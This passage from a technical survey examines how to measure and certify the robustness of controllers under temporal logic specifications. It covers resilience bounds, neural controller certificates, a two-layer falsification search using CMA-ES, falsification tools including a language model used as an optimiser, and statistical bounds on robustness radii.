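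Ait Si, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Maximally Resilient Controllers under Temporal Logic Specifications*, turn the measurement into a design method by optimising the controller's parameters and ε together to make ε as large as possible. Their simulated mobile robot must be in one region at step 2 and in another from step 4 to step 6, without leaving a surrounding area. The best linear controller they found tolerates disturbances of up to 0.0686 per step. Their conditions for a linear system are exact, but the optimisation is not convex and they solved it with a local method, so a better controller may exist. For nonlinear systems they sample disturbance sequences instead of covering them all. With 500 samples, a cruise controller reached an ε of 0.0305. At 99 percent confidence, the chance that a new sequence from the same distribution breaks the specification is at most 4.6 percent. This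 bound is probabilistic, so a worst-case disturbance may still cause a failure.

In continuous time the disturbance can change at every instant. Das, Monir and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-Time Systems*, enclose all disturbed trajectories in a tube around the undisturbed one and look for the largest disturbance bound ε at which the tube still satisfies an STL formula. This ε is a lower bound on the disturbance the system can tolerate. In their traffic example, an autonomous car must stay at least 3 metres from a fire truck at a crossing for ten seconds. The method certifies safety for speed disturbances of up to 2.09 metres per second, and in simulation a disturbance of 3 metres per second led to a collision. The certificate depends on a linearised model of the vehicles. Checking the tube at each instant is enough for an "always" formula such as this one,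 but not for an "eventually" formula, because the curves in the tube may reach the target at different times and a trajectory that moves between them can miss it entirely.

Some published figures fail a check by hand. Saoud and colleagues report that a nine-room building tolerates outside temperatures up to 2.23 °C above or below nominal. With their printed parameters, rooms that all start at 24 °C cool to 20.9 °C after three steps even without a disturbance. This is below the target range of 21 to 22 °C, so the margin should be zero. Das and colleagues report that an electric motor stays within safe limits, including a current that never becomes negative, under disturbances of up to 0.2089. But a constant disturbance of −0.2 in the current equation, which is within that margin, drives the current to about −0.1. Their 1,000 simulated trajectories did not show this, probably because random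 disturbances largely cancel over time. Misprints may explain both discrepancies, but neither figure is usable as published.

Disturbances that change over time and fixed parameter changes are different threats, but a bound on one can sometimes cover the other. In the scalar plant at its nominal gain, a disturbance limit of ε lets the error approach 2ε, so the resilience is 0.25. The plant's own disturbance uses 0.1 of this, leaving 0.15. A gain error Δg adds −0.5·Δg·x to each step, which is at most 0.25·|Δg| while |x| stays within 0.5. The remaining 0.15 therefore covers gain errors of up to 0.6, even if the gain fluctuates from step to step. This happens to equal the safety radius. For gains above nominal, the bound is too cautious, since it stops at 1.6 although every fixed gain up to 3.6 is safe. This is because a stronger gain adds a push that opposes the error, while the resilience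 calculation assumes that every push goes in the worst direction.

A policy that tolerates every fixed parameter setting in a range can still fail when the parameters vary during a run. With resilience, raising ε only adds trajectories, so a system that tolerates one value of ε also tolerates every smaller value. Parameter regions lack this property and can contain safe areas beyond the first failure.

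### Finite-state systems

If the environment has finitely many states, an algorithm can in principle compute the controller's whole tolerance, because there are only finitely many ways to change the environment. Meira-Góes, Kang and colleagues treat an extra transition as the unit of change. They gave a general method for computing the tolerance in 2021 and a faster one for requirements of the form "never enter a bad state".

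A small invented example shows what the result looks like. A tank has water levels 0 to 3, and level 3 is an overflow. The controller fills at level 0 and drains at levels 1 and 2. In the designer's model filling raises the level by one and draining lowers it by one, so the tank alternates between 0 and 1. From the three levels where the controller acts, nine other moves are conceivable:

| Extra moves | Effect |
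|---|---|
| 0→0, 1→1, 2→0, 2→2 | always harmless |
| 0→3, 1→3 | always an overflow |
| 0→2, 1→2 | harmless unless 2→3 is also possible |
| 2→3 | harmless unless 0→2 or 1→2 is also possible |

The nine moves form 512 possible sets, and the controller tolerates 80 of them. Removing a move from a tolerated set never causes an overflow, so all 80 can be described by two maximal sets that contain the others. One maximal set confines the water to levels 0 and 1, so it allows any move from level 2. The other confines the water to levels 0, 1 and 2 and excludes the move 2→3. There is no single largest set because the designer can assume either that draining works at level 2 or that the water never reaches level 2, and either assumption is enough to prevent an overflow.

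This answer is complete, which is rarely possible with continuous parameters. The computation grows quickly, however, because a system with n states and m actions has up to n²m possible transitions and therefore up to 2^(n²m) sets of transitions. Applying the method to a robot also requires approximating its physics with finitely many states in a way that never omits a dangerous move.

### Certificates for neural controllers

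A neural controller has known weights, so its equations are available, but they are too nonlinear for the linear formulas. Certificates instead use a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the rest point and positive at every other state. If no step of the closed loop can increase V, a trajectory that starts where V ≤ c never leaves that region. A storage function generalises this by letting V rise by no more than an allowance that depends on the disturbance and the output. In both cases, checking the condition for a single step from every state in the region is enough to cover trajectories of any length.

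To check the condition, an engineer has to know what the network might output anywhere in the region. In the scalar plant, suppose the engineer knows only that the network's output lies between −0.4x and −0.6x. The largest error after one step from |x| = 0.5 is then 0.5 times the larger of |1 − 0.4g| and |1 − 0.6g|, plus 0.1 for the disturbance. This stays within 0.5 for gains from 0.5 to 3, which certifies a radius of 0.5. If the known range is instead −0.25x to −0.75x, the lowest certified gain rises to 0.8 and the certified radius shrinks to 0.2. The network may be the same in both cases, because looser bounds on its output reduce the certified radius without making the controller less robust.

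Splitting the input region gives tighter bounds on a network's output. For example, the network u = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, has outputs between 0 and 1 when x is between −1 and 1. Bounding each term separately gives a range from −1 to 2, because it treats the terms as independent. Splitting the inputs at zero narrows the range to between 0 and 2, and further splits narrow it more. The verifier α,β-CROWN combines this splitting with linear bounds that preserve dependencies between terms.

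In *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026) apply this verifier to a simulated inverted pendulum. The motor is barely strong enough to hold the pendulum horizontal, and the controller is a small recurrent network with eight ReLU units and two internal states. The uncertainty is an unknown extra torque of at most 25 percent of the commanded torque. This covers every actuator gain from 0.75 to 1.25, whether fixed or varying over time.

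Training alternates between attack and repair. A gradient search looks for states and uncertainties at which the certificate's conditions fail worst, and the algorithm then adjusts the controller and the storage function to remove those failures. When the search finds no failures for several rounds in a row, the region grows. After training, α,β-CROWN tries to prove the conditions over the largest region it can. The result is an area of starting angles and angular velocities from which the pendulum is provably stable under all the allowed uncertainties:

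| Method | Certified area (rad · rad/s) | Total time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear matrix inequalities | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| α,β-CROWN, before training | 6.0 | 21 |
| Storage function trained, controller fixed | 7.1 | 106 |
| Controller and storage function trained together | 8.1 | 115 |

The older baseline, based on linear matrix inequalities, uses quadratic bounds in place of the sine in the pendulum's equation, the motor's torque limit and the network's ReLUs. The result rose from 0.80 to 6.0 with the same controller and storage function, so most of the improvement came from better checking. Joint training added a further 35 percent.

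Junnarkar and colleagues fixed the uncertainty at 25 percent and enlarged the set of starting states, so these areas are not radii. But the certificate also proves that the state never leaves the certified region. So for runs that start inside that region, the robustness radius in actuator gain is at least 0.25 under any specification whose limits contain the region. The proof applies to a discrete-time model of the pendulum with steps of 0.01 seconds, and the verifier leaves out a small neighbourhood of the rest point.

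Conservatism seems to be a modest problem at this scale. In a companion experiment with an outside disturbance on the motor torque, the verifier certified an area of 12.5, and the attacks found no violation up to 13.1. The number of state variables is a greater obstacle. The pendulum and its controller together have four, and verifying the jointly trained version took 96 minutes on a fast graphics card. In the worst case, the number of pieces the verifier must check grows exponentially with the number of variables, and a robot arm with seven joints has fourteen before counting its controller.

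The equations may also be wrong, and more computing cannot correct this. Abuduweili and Liu studied controllers designed on Koopman models, in which a network maps a robot's state to a longer list of numbers that change almost linearly. They prove that stability carries over from the learned model to the real system, near the target, if the model's first-order error there is smaller than the stability radius d₁. On four simulated tasks with unstable targets, all 40 standard controllers stabilised their own learned models but were unstable near the target on the simulated machine. One model predicted that a double cart-pole would recover from a tilt of 0.6 degrees, but the pole fell. When they built a separately fitted linear approximation of the machine into the model, all 40 controllers were stable.

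## Searching by simulation for the smallest violating deviation

The calculations above need accurate equations for the machine. For many learned controllers, the best available model is a simulator, which returns a trajectory for any setting of its constants but gives no formula for the radius. An engineer can still run the policy at many settings and look for failures. Under strict satisfaction, if any trajectory at a setting violates the safety requirement, the robustness radius is at most that setting's distance from the nominal point.

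Checking a grid soon takes too much computation as parameters are added. To map the safe and unsafe areas, Zhang and colleagues divided the ranges of two parameters into 20 × 20 cells and searched each cell for a violation, which took 400 searches. Their cart-pole benchmark varies four parameters, which would take 160,000 searches at the same resolution. They used the grid only for illustration and used an optimiser to find the nearest failure.

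### The two-layer algorithm

A violation consists of a setting δ and a trajectory at that setting that breaks φ. The 2024 algorithm searches for the two in separate layers, an arrangement that Zhang and colleagues describe as bi-level optimisation. The upper layer proposes settings. At each setting, the lower layer looks for the worst trajectory by varying whatever can differ between runs, such as the starting state or, for an engine controller, the driver's use of the pedal. The steps are:

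1. Choose some candidate deviations from the domain of interest.
2. For each candidate δ, set the simulator's constants to δ.
3. Run the policy many times at δ and search for the lowest satisfaction value. The result γ is an estimate of Γ(δ).
4. Give δ a score based on γ and on its distance from δ₀.
5. Update the record of the best violating deviation so far.
6. Use the scores to draw new candidates and return to step 2, until the budget of simulations runs out.

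The estimate γ can be too high but never too low. If the lower layer misses the worst trajectory, γ is higher than Γ(δ) and an unsafe setting may pass as safe. A negative γ always means that the setting is unsafe, because it comes from a trajectory that the simulator produced.

The algorithm leaves the scoring function open. If any violation will do, the score can be γ. Finding the smallest violating deviation requires a score that also accounts for distance. One simple rule ranks every violating setting above every safe one, then orders the violating settings by distance, nearest first, and the safe ones by γ, lowest first. In the scalar plant, whose nominal gain is 1, suppose the candidates are gains of 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8. Over long runs their worst-case satisfaction values are about −0.50, −0.17, 0.17 and 0.25. The rule ranks 0.3 first, then 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8. The edge of the tolerance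 region is at 0.4, between the top-ranked violating candidate (0.3) and the top-ranked safe one (0.6), so new candidates should fall between those two.

Ordinary falsification stops at the first violation because one is enough. In their 2023 version, Zhang and colleagues let the lower layer continue until it had found the lowest value it could, to direct the upper layer towards regions where violations are more likely. If the lower layer stopped early, the gains 0.2 and 0.3 might both return −0.01, and the upper layer could not determine which was deeper in the unsafe region. The simple rule above would not use this information, because it ranks violations by distance alone, but any score that uses the size of a negative γ depends on it. The drawback of continuing is that every violating candidate uses its full share of simulations.

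A one-layer search would treat the environment parameters and the starting state as one list of unknowns and minimise a combined objective. Zhang and colleagues expected such a search to settle in local minima, since the satisfaction value of a complex system has many of them. Adding distance to the satisfaction value also favours severe violations over those at small deviations. With two layers, they could also swap either optimiser for another and give the upper layer information that concerns only deviations.

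### One update of CMA-ES

The new candidates in step 6 come from CMA-ES, the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, which Hansen and Ostermeier introduced in 1996. It draws candidates from a normal distribution with mean m, step size σ and covariance matrix C. The matrix sets the shape of the cloud of candidates, which can be stretched in one direction and narrow in another. An update begins by drawing λ candidates:

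xᵢ = m + σ·yᵢ, with yᵢ ~ N(0, C).

The algorithm then scores the candidates, sorts them from best to worst and keeps the best μ of them. These receive positive weights w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ … that add up to 1. If y₍ᵢ₎ is the step that led to the i-th best candidate, the average good step is ȳ = Σ wᵢ·y₍ᵢ₎, and the mean moves along it:

m ← m + σ·ȳ.

The covariance matrix changes so that steps like the successful ones become more likely:

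C ← (1 − c₁ − c_μ)·C + c₁·p·pᵀ + c_μ·Σ wᵢ·y₍ᵢ₎·y₍ᵢ₎ᵀ.

Here c₁ and c_μ are small learning rates, and p is a fading sum of the average steps from recent updates, which stretches the cloud along a direction that the search has been following. A similar fading sum q, rescaled so that the shape of C doesn't affect its length, controls the step size:

σ ← σ·exp[ (c_σ/d)·(‖q‖/E − 1) ],

where E is the length q would have on average if the steps were random, and c_σ and d set the speed of the change. Recent steps that point the same way make q long and σ grow. Steps that cancel out make it shrink, which lets the search close in on a point.

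Suppose a search over two scaled parameters starts from m = (0, 0), σ = 0.1 and C equal to the identity matrix, and the two best candidates came from the steps (−1, −0.5) and (−1.5, 0.5), with weights 0.7 and 0.3. Then ȳ = (−1.15, −0.20), and the mean moves to (−0.115, −0.020). If we set c_μ = 0.2 and leave out the term in p, the variance of the next steps rises to 1.075 for the first parameter and falls to 0.85 for the second. Both good candidates moved mainly along the first parameter, so the next candidates will spread out more in that direction.

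CMA-ES uses only the order of the scores, so it doesn't need derivatives, which a black-box simulator can't supply. In preliminary tests by Zhang and colleagues, it did better than other evolutionary methods, and they used it in the lower layer as well. But when many candidates have the same score, ranking them doesn't show where to search next. In 2023 Zhang and colleagues ran into this problem with a hand-designed cart-pole controller. Its satisfaction value stayed at its maximum over a wide area and then dropped abruptly, so CMA-ES had difficulty converging on the edge of that area. The number of updates is also small, about sixteen for 100 candidates with the customary population of six for two parameters.

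### Comparing worst trajectories

Two settings can have nearly equal satisfaction values although one of them is much closer to a failure. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a heuristic that compares the worst trajectory at a candidate setting, Tr_δ, with the worst trajectory at the nominal point. Each trajectory becomes one long vector of numbers, and the measure is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

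similarity(δ) = (Tr_δ · Tr_δ₀) / (‖Tr_δ‖ · ‖Tr_δ₀‖).

A value of 1 means that the vectors point the same way. The reasoning is that a policy overfits to the constants of its training simulator, so near those constants its worst trajectory should resemble the nominal one. Farther from them, the resemblance should fade and a violation should become more likely, so the heuristic prioritizes settings with low similarity. The paper gives no formula for combining similarity with distance and γ in the final score.

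The two safe CarRun deviations discussed earlier illustrate the idea:

| Deviation | Distance | Lowest satisfaction value found | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| [16.566, 0.409] | 0.190 | 0.130 | 0.900 |
| [15.136, 0.447] | 0.184 | 0.125 | 0.995 |

The deviation [15.136, 0.447] has a satisfaction value very slightly closer to a violation than that of [16.566, 0.409]. However, its worst trajectory is almost parallel to the nominal one, at an angle of about 6 degrees, compared with about 26 degrees for [16.566, 0.409]. The heuristic therefore ranks [16.566, 0.409] first and directs the search towards it. The example does not test which of the two directions reaches a violation first.

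The premise is open to doubt. Overfitting is an assumption here, and it should hold less well for a policy that an engineer trained on varied constants. A trajectory can also change a great deal without becoming more dangerous, or become dangerous without changing direction. Both happen in the scalar plant over ten steps, if the trajectories being compared start with a push in the same direction:

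| Gain | Largest error | Specification | Similarity to nominal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (nominal) | 0.20 | met | 1 |
| 3 | 0.20 | met | −0.06 |
| 0.3 | 0.54 | violated | 0.97 |

At a gain of 3 the controller overcorrects, so the worst trajectory alternates between positive and negative errors. It looks nothing like the nominal trajectory, but its errors are exactly as large. At a gain of 0.3 the error builds up in the same direction as in the nominal trajectory but grows too big. The cosine doesn't depend on a vector's length, so it barely changes. In this plant the heuristic would therefore draw the search towards high gains, where the nearest failure is 2.6 away, although the nearest failure at low gains is only 0.6 away.

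Cosine similarity also depends on units. Suppose that at one moment the nominal trajectory has a position of 1 metre and a speed of 10 metres per second, and the deviated one has a position of −1 metre and the same speed. The cosine similarity between these two states is 0.98, but it becomes −0.98 if position is measured in centimetres and speed is still in metres per second.

The choice of origin matters just as much. If positions are measured from the centre line, a car that drifts 0.1 and then 0.2 metres to the left has a similarity of −1 with one that drifts equally far to the right. If they are measured from a wall two metres to the side of the centre line, the similarity of the same two drifts is 0.999. In a symmetric task, drifting left or right may be equally bad, so even two searches at the nominal point could return "worst" trajectories with a similarity of −1. An engineer can choose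 the units and origin, for example by measuring every quantity from the middle of its safe range and dividing it by its limit, but the results will depend on that choice.

The heuristic cannot produce a false violation, because it affects only which deviations the search tries. A poor heuristic wastes simulations, so experiments are needed to tell whether it helps on average.

### Results on six systems

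Zhang and colleagues compared three searches: a one-layer search with existing tools, the two-layer search with CMA-ES, and the same two-layer search with the heuristic. They ran each search three times per system, with 10,000 simulations per run. In the two-layer searches, each run tested 100 deviations with 100 simulations each. The table gives the smallest normalised distance at which any of the three runs found a violation.

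| System | Parameters that can vary | One layer | Two layers | Two layers with heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | cart mass, pole mass, pole length, push | 0.300 | 0.285 | 0.256 |
| Lunar lander | wind, turbulence, gravity | none found | 0.026 | 0.020 |
| CarCircle | force, speed and steering multipliers | 0.143 | 0.102 | 0.068 |
| CarRun | speed and steering multipliers | 0.191 | 0.161 | 0.156 |
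| Adaptive cruise control | car's mass, limits on lead car's acceleration | not possible | 0.110 | 0.138 |
| Water tank | inflow and outflow rates | 0.299 | 0.296 | 0.319 |

The plain two-layer search found a nearer violation than the one-layer search in all four systems where both reported a distance. It reduced the distance by 29 percent for CarCircle but only 1 percent for the water tank. The difference was greater for the lunar lander, where the one-layer search found no violations although some lie very close to the nominal point. Cruise control has no one-layer result because the tool couldn't represent its parameters, so the missing entry isn't evidence about one-layer search in general.

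The heuristic reduced the smallest distance found in four systems but increased it in two, by 25 percent in adaptive cruise control and 8 percent in the water tank, which is worse than the one-layer result. It also increased the number of violations found in five of the six systems, for example from 68 to 109 in CarRun and from 43 to 110 in cruise control. The average distance of these violations rose in four systems, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to wider exploration.

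Three runs are too few to be sure of most of these differences, and the table shows only the best of the three. Zhang and colleagues reported every run separately in the 2023 study, which gives an idea of how much runs vary. Three CMA-ES runs on CarRun, each with 100 deviations, found smallest distances of 0.14, 0.21 and 0.15. The improvement from 0.161 to 0.156 is much smaller than that spread and could be chance. The three runs for cruise control with a learned controller found 0.13, 0.11 and 0.17, so the heuristic's worse result there could also be chance. The improvement in CarCircle, from 0.102 to 0.068, is the most convincing in absolute terms.

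### Random sampling against CMA-ES

The 2023 study also compared CMA-ES in the upper layer with uniform random sampling, which draws every deviation independently from the whole domain. Both methods had three runs of 100 deviations each, and both used CMA-ES in the lower layer. For the main comparison, Zhang and colleagues varied two parameters in each system.

Random sampling found more violations than CMA-ES in eight of the ten combinations of system and controller where either method found any. On CarCircle it found 98 over three runs, against 22 for CMA-ES. A lower count is expected from a working optimiser, because CMA-ES concentrates its candidates around the edge of the tolerance region, where many are safe, while random samples also land deep inside the unsafe areas. Random sampling did badly when the unsafe area was small. With one of the cruise controllers it found only one violation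 in 300 attempts over three runs, whereas every CMA-ES run found at least one.

On average, CMA-ES found nearer violations than random sampling did, except on cart-pole. For CarRun, its three runs averaged 0.36, 0.31 and 0.28, compared with 0.43, 0.39 and 0.42 for random sampling. But only the nearest violation limits the radius, and by that measure CMA-ES has a smaller advantage. It found the nearest violation in seven of the ten combinations, sometimes by a small margin, such as 0.14 against 0.15 for CarRun.

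CMA-ES has a more consistent advantage with three or four parameters, where it found the nearest violation in all seven combinations that Zhang and colleagues tested. Geometry explains at least part of the change. If every parameter range has width 1 and the nominal point is in the middle, about 13 of 100 random samples fall within 0.2 of that point when there are two parameters, but on average fewer than one does when there are four. Random sampling therefore rarely tests points close to the nominal one when the number of parameters is realistic.

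However, CMA-ES is less dependable than it appears from these totals. One of its runs on the four-parameter cart-pole found no violations, while every run of random sampling on the same problem found between 10 and 18. Testing a few random samples takes little compute and helps guard against a search that starts in the wrong place.

### Falsification tools

The lower layer's task has also been studied on its own. In ordinary falsification, the machine's constants are fixed, and the search is for a starting state or a time-varying input that leads to a violation. Zhang and colleagues used two established tools for their one-layer searches: Breach, a Matlab toolbox, and PSY-TaLiRo, its Python counterpart. These tools can also treat constants as unknowns, but they have no separate layer for finding the smallest change.

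*ARCH-COMP 2021 Category Report* (Ernst, Arcaini and colleagues, 2021) describes the strategy Breach used, which is typical and quite simple. Breach first tried up to 64 "corner" inputs, in which every value is at its minimum or maximum, and filled the rest of its first 100 simulations with evenly scattered samples. From the most promising of these it started a Nelder–Mead search, which repeatedly replaces the worst of a small group of points with a better one. If Breach consistently solves a problem within 100 simulations, extreme inputs or a brief random search are probably enough to find a violation.

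ARCH-COMP is a friendly competition in which tools look for violations in a shared set of simulated systems. Its main measures are the number of successful runs and the average number of simulations a successful run needs. Anyone with the same model can, in principle, easily check a reported violation by replaying it, but the organisers only began checking violations independently in 2021. Ernst and colleagues write that these checks uncovered configuration errors and computational discrepancies.

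In one of the competition's tasks, a simulated car with an automatic transmission must not exceed a speed of 120 in its first 20 seconds, and the tool controls the throttle and brake. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) describes the pedals with ten numbers, seven for the throttle and three for the brake. Setting the first three throttle values to full and the rest to zero gives a top speed of 119.6 within the 20 seconds. Setting all seven to full gives 120.2, a violation. Random sampling found no violation in ten runs of up to 1,500 simulations each, because it would have to draw several extreme values at once.

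Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues compared results on 21 specifications from the 2025 competition, the latest available to them. A tool named FReaK was the best entrant on 20. After an initial simulation, FReaK fits a linear Koopman model of the system, calculates the most dangerous input for that model, and tries it on the original system. It found a violation in all ten runs on each of the 20 specifications, and the average number of simulations ranged from 1 to 192 across specifications. On one transmission task it needed an average of 6.2 simulations, compared with 251.3 for random sampling.

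### Surrogate models and language models

FReaK is efficient because its surrogate, an approximate model that takes little compute, replaces most of the full simulations. *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson, 2026) uses a nonlinear surrogate instead. It trains a neural network to predict how fast the state changes, then searches for a short formula that reproduces the network's predictions. An optimal-control solver can use the formula's exact derivatives to find the input that minimises the satisfaction value. The method then tests this input on the original system. If the input doesn't cause a violation there, the method adds the new trajectory to the training data and repeats the cycle.

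Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues use a language model as the optimiser. Their prompt contains the STL formula, the names and ranges of the inputs, and the ten most recent attempts with their satisfaction values. It also includes samples of the resulting output signals and the moment that determined each satisfaction value. The language model returns one new input, the simulator runs it, and the result goes into the next prompt.

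Both groups tested their methods on a neural controller that keeps a magnet at a changing reference height. The table shows the average number of simulations in successful runs, followed by the number of successful runs out of ten.

| Specification | Random sampling | FReaK | Surrogate with optimal control | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnet settles after a change, narrow tolerance | 38.6 (10) | 2.0 (10) | 3.0 (10) | 97.0 (1) |
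| Magnet settles after a change, wider tolerance | none | 30.9 (10) | 2.4 (10) | none |
| Three conditions on the first three seconds | none | 192.3 (10) | 4.8 (6) | 1.0 (10) |

Competition entrants could use 1,500 simulations per run, the language model 100 and the surrogate method only 10. Kötz and colleagues took the competitors' figures from the 2024 competition without rerunning the tools. They also did not count violations that turned up when their solver had failed to converge. That is reasonable when judging a method, but a violation found by luck is just as real, so their success rate in practical use might be higher than the table shows. The magnet was their only test system, and they chose it partly because it has no abrupt switches between modes. Their method can't yet handle such switches, which are frequent in a robot whose feet make and break contact with the ground.

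The language model beat the best competition entrant on 12 of the 21 specifications and tied it on two. On six specifications, it found a violation with its first simulation in every run. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues attribute the results to the meaning that the prompt conveys, and an experiment with a smaller language model partly supports this explanation. When the prompt only numbered the inputs, that model needed an average of 25.2 simulations to find a violation of the car's speed limit and failed in one of ten runs. When the prompt included the formula and names such as "throttle" and "speed", it needed an average of 1.4 and never failed.

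Meaning can't be the whole explanation, because the smaller model also broke the three-condition magnet specification on its first attempt in every run, even when the prompt contained neither names nor the formula. A very simple guess, such as a constant input, may be enough there. On one specification about a line of cars, the extra information reduced successes from ten runs to seven and raised the average from 12 simulations to 29. The benchmarks have been public for years, and the study doesn't test whether the language models' training data included them. On four specifications the main model never found a violation. Two of these concern gear changes, where the satisfaction value stays on fixed levels and gives the search little guidance, much like the flat area for CMA-ES in cart-pole.

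These methods search for inputs at fixed constants, so none of them measures a robustness radius, but they could serve as the lower layer of a search that does. The budget of 10,000 simulations would cover 2,000 deviations instead of 100 if five simulations were enough to find the worst trajectory at each setting, but the actual number would be lower for two reasons. First, the published averages count only successful runs, whereas at a safe setting there is no violation to find, so the lower layer always uses its whole budget. Second, the tools stop at the first violation, while the upper layer may need the lowest satisfaction value. A surrogate would have to be retrained for every δ unless δ were one of its inputs.

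The obstacle to using a language model is time. The best one in the study took 82 seconds per attempt on the transmission tasks, so 10,000 sequential attempts would take more than nine days. Using it only to propose the upper layer's 100 deviations would take a little over two hours, and names such as "pole mass" and "push force" might help it there, as "throttle" did for the car.

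## What a finite search proves about the radius and the risk

If one of these searches finds a violation at distance d, the simulated system's radius is at most d. A search that finds no violation proves no lower bound on the radius, because a violation may still occur at a setting or starting state it didn't try.

A search that finds no violations can be misleading. The one-layer search of the lunar lander by Zhang and colleagues found none in 30,000 simulations, although violations exist at distances as small as 0.020. A search that does find violations can also miss nearer ones, so the smallest distance found for CarRun, 0.156, is only an upper bound on the radius, which could be much smaller.

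### Two ways to miss a violation

The upper layer can miss a small unsafe pocket. Suppose that two parameters each have a range of width 1 and that the unsafe settings form a disc of radius 0.02. The disc covers 0.13 percent of the area, so 100 uniform random samples have about a 12 percent chance of hitting it. The points of a 20 × 20 grid are 0.05 apart, so the disc can fit between them. With four parameters, a ball of the same radius fills less than a millionth of the domain, and even 10,000 samples have less than a 1 percent chance of hitting it. An optimiser does better only if the satisfaction values around the pocket fall towards it.

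The lower layer can miss the bad trajectory even at a setting the upper layer tested. For instance, at a gain of 0.39, the scalar plant fails only after eighteen steps of nearly worst-case disturbance. If the lower layer drew every disturbance uniformly between −0.1 and 0.1, the chance of a violation in an eighteen-step run would be about 4 in 10³⁶. A lower layer that starts with extreme inputs would find the violation almost at once by holding the disturbance at 0.1.

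Zhang et al. (2023) acknowledge that their lower layer may not reliably find the lowest satisfaction value, so they used the same algorithm, configuration and budget for every system. This makes the comparison between search methods fairer but doesn't make missed violations less likely.

Both errors make the reported distance too large. To check for the second, an engineer can rerun the lower layer with a larger budget or a different algorithm at the apparently safe settings nearest the nominal point. Any violations found this way are ones the first run missed. If there are none, the main remaining doubt is about untested settings.

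### Confidence after a run of passes

Independent random samples support a statistical conclusion even when none of them fails. If each run violates the specification with probability p, the chance that n independent runs all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is high enough to push this below 5 percent, an unbroken run of passes would be a surprise. With 95 percent confidence, therefore,

p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

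This limit is roughly 3/n for n runs, or about 3 percent for 100 runs and 0.03 percent for 10,000. Lowering it to one in a million takes about three million runs.

The same formula applies to the worst value in a sample. If the lowest satisfaction value in n runs is 0.2, then with 95 percent confidence the probability that another run falls below 0.2 is at most 1 − 0.05^(1/n). *Order Statistics and Probabilistic Robust Control* (2008) credits sample-size bounds of this kind to Tempo, Bai and Dabbene, and to Khargonekar and Tikku. The required number of runs doesn't depend on the number of parameters, unlike the number of points in a grid.

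The meaning of p depends on how the engineer drew the samples. In the 2023 study, a search of the engine fuel system found no violations. It included 300 uniform random settings for each of two controllers. Zhang and colleagues describe the system as "always robust" in Toyota's parameter range, which a finite search cannot establish. For each controller, the random samples show only, with 95 percent confidence, that the lower layer would have found a violation at less than 1 percent of the settings in that range. Here n is 300, even though each setting took many simulations, because only the settings were drawn independently.

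A limit on p does not set a minimum for the robustness radius, because even a small unsafe area could lie right beside the nominal point. In a unit square, an unsafe area of one percent could be a disc of radius 0.056. After 10,000 passes, there could still be an unsafe disc of radius 0.01 beside the nominal point, so the robustness radius could be close to zero.

The formula requires independent samples from the distribution that p refers to. An adaptive search such as CMA-ES violates both conditions because it uses earlier results to choose each new candidate. If it converges on a small safe region, thousands of passes may provide almost no information about the rest of the space. The remedy is to draw a fresh random sample after the search and apply the formula to that sample alone.

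### Mapping the whole boundary

A map of the boundary between safe and unsafe settings would show the radius, the direction of the nearest failure and the shape of the tolerance region. *Active Sampling for Closed-loop Statistical Verification of Uncertain Nonlinear Systems* (Quindlen, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) estimates such a map from a limited number of simulations. Its systems are deterministic, and the starting state is either fixed or one of the parameters, so one simulation is enough to tell whether a setting is safe, and there is no lower layer.

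They first run a small set of simulations and record the satisfaction value of each. To these values they fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a normal distribution for the value at every other setting. Its mean μ follows nearby measurements, and its standard deviation s grows with distance from them. The predicted probability that a setting is safe is P = Φ(μ/s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The next simulation goes to the setting with the highest classification entropy,

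H = −P·log₂P − (1 − P)·log₂(1 − P),

which reaches its maximum of 1 when safe and unsafe are equally likely. The new result goes into the model, and the cycle repeats until the budget runs out.

Three invented candidates show how this rule differs from two older ones:

| Candidate | μ | s | Probability of being safe | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.01 | 98% | 0.16 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.20 | 60% | 0.97 |
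| C | 0.60 | 0.30 | 98% | 0.16 |

The entropy rule chooses B. A rule that picks the mean closest to zero would choose A, and one that picks the largest standard deviation would choose C. A and C are both almost certainly safe already, so simulating either would rarely change the map.

Quindlen and colleagues reduced prediction error by up to 50 percent compared with existing techniques on three nonlinear systems. Their version for random systems, in *Closed-Loop Statistical Verification of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems Subject to Parametric Uncertainties* (Quindlen, Topcu and colleagues, 2017), reduced it by up to 35 percent, also in three case studies.

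The accuracy of the predicted probabilities depends on the model's assumptions about how smoothly the satisfaction value varies. Quindlen and colleagues estimate this smoothness from the same few simulations, and they note that standard Gaussian processes have difficulty with many parameters. Learned controllers may be especially hard to model because the value can change abruptly. For a learned water-tank controller, Zhang and colleagues saw it drop suddenly from positive to negative near an inflow rate of 0.1. A model that assumes gradual change could put the boundary in the wrong place. If the system is random and a lower-layer search supplies the values, missing unsafe trajectories can make the safe area look larger than it is.

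The nearest point on the mapped boundary gives an estimate of the radius, which could be too high or too low. If a simulation just beyond that point produces a violation, it proves an upper bound on the radius.

### Bracketing the radius

A lower bound has to come from a proof, such as the certificates for known models. Together with a violation from a search, it encloses the radius:

certified distance ≤ r ≤ smallest violating distance found.

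In the scalar plant, knowing only that the network's output lies between −0.4x and −0.6x certified a radius of 0.5. If a search finds a violation at a gain of 0.39, the radius lies between 0.5 and 0.61. If the network computes −0.5x, the true radius is 0.6, so almost all of the gap comes from the certificate being conservative. Tighter bounds on the network's output would then narrow the gap far more than additional simulations would.

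Control engineers already use lower and upper bounds for other quantities. In *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis*, Chen, Zhou and Aravena (2007) point out that H-infinity norm calculations produce a lower and an upper bound, and that the gap between them must fall below a set tolerance. They describe a similar situation for the structured singular value, whose reciprocal is the size of the smallest destabilising change of a given structure.

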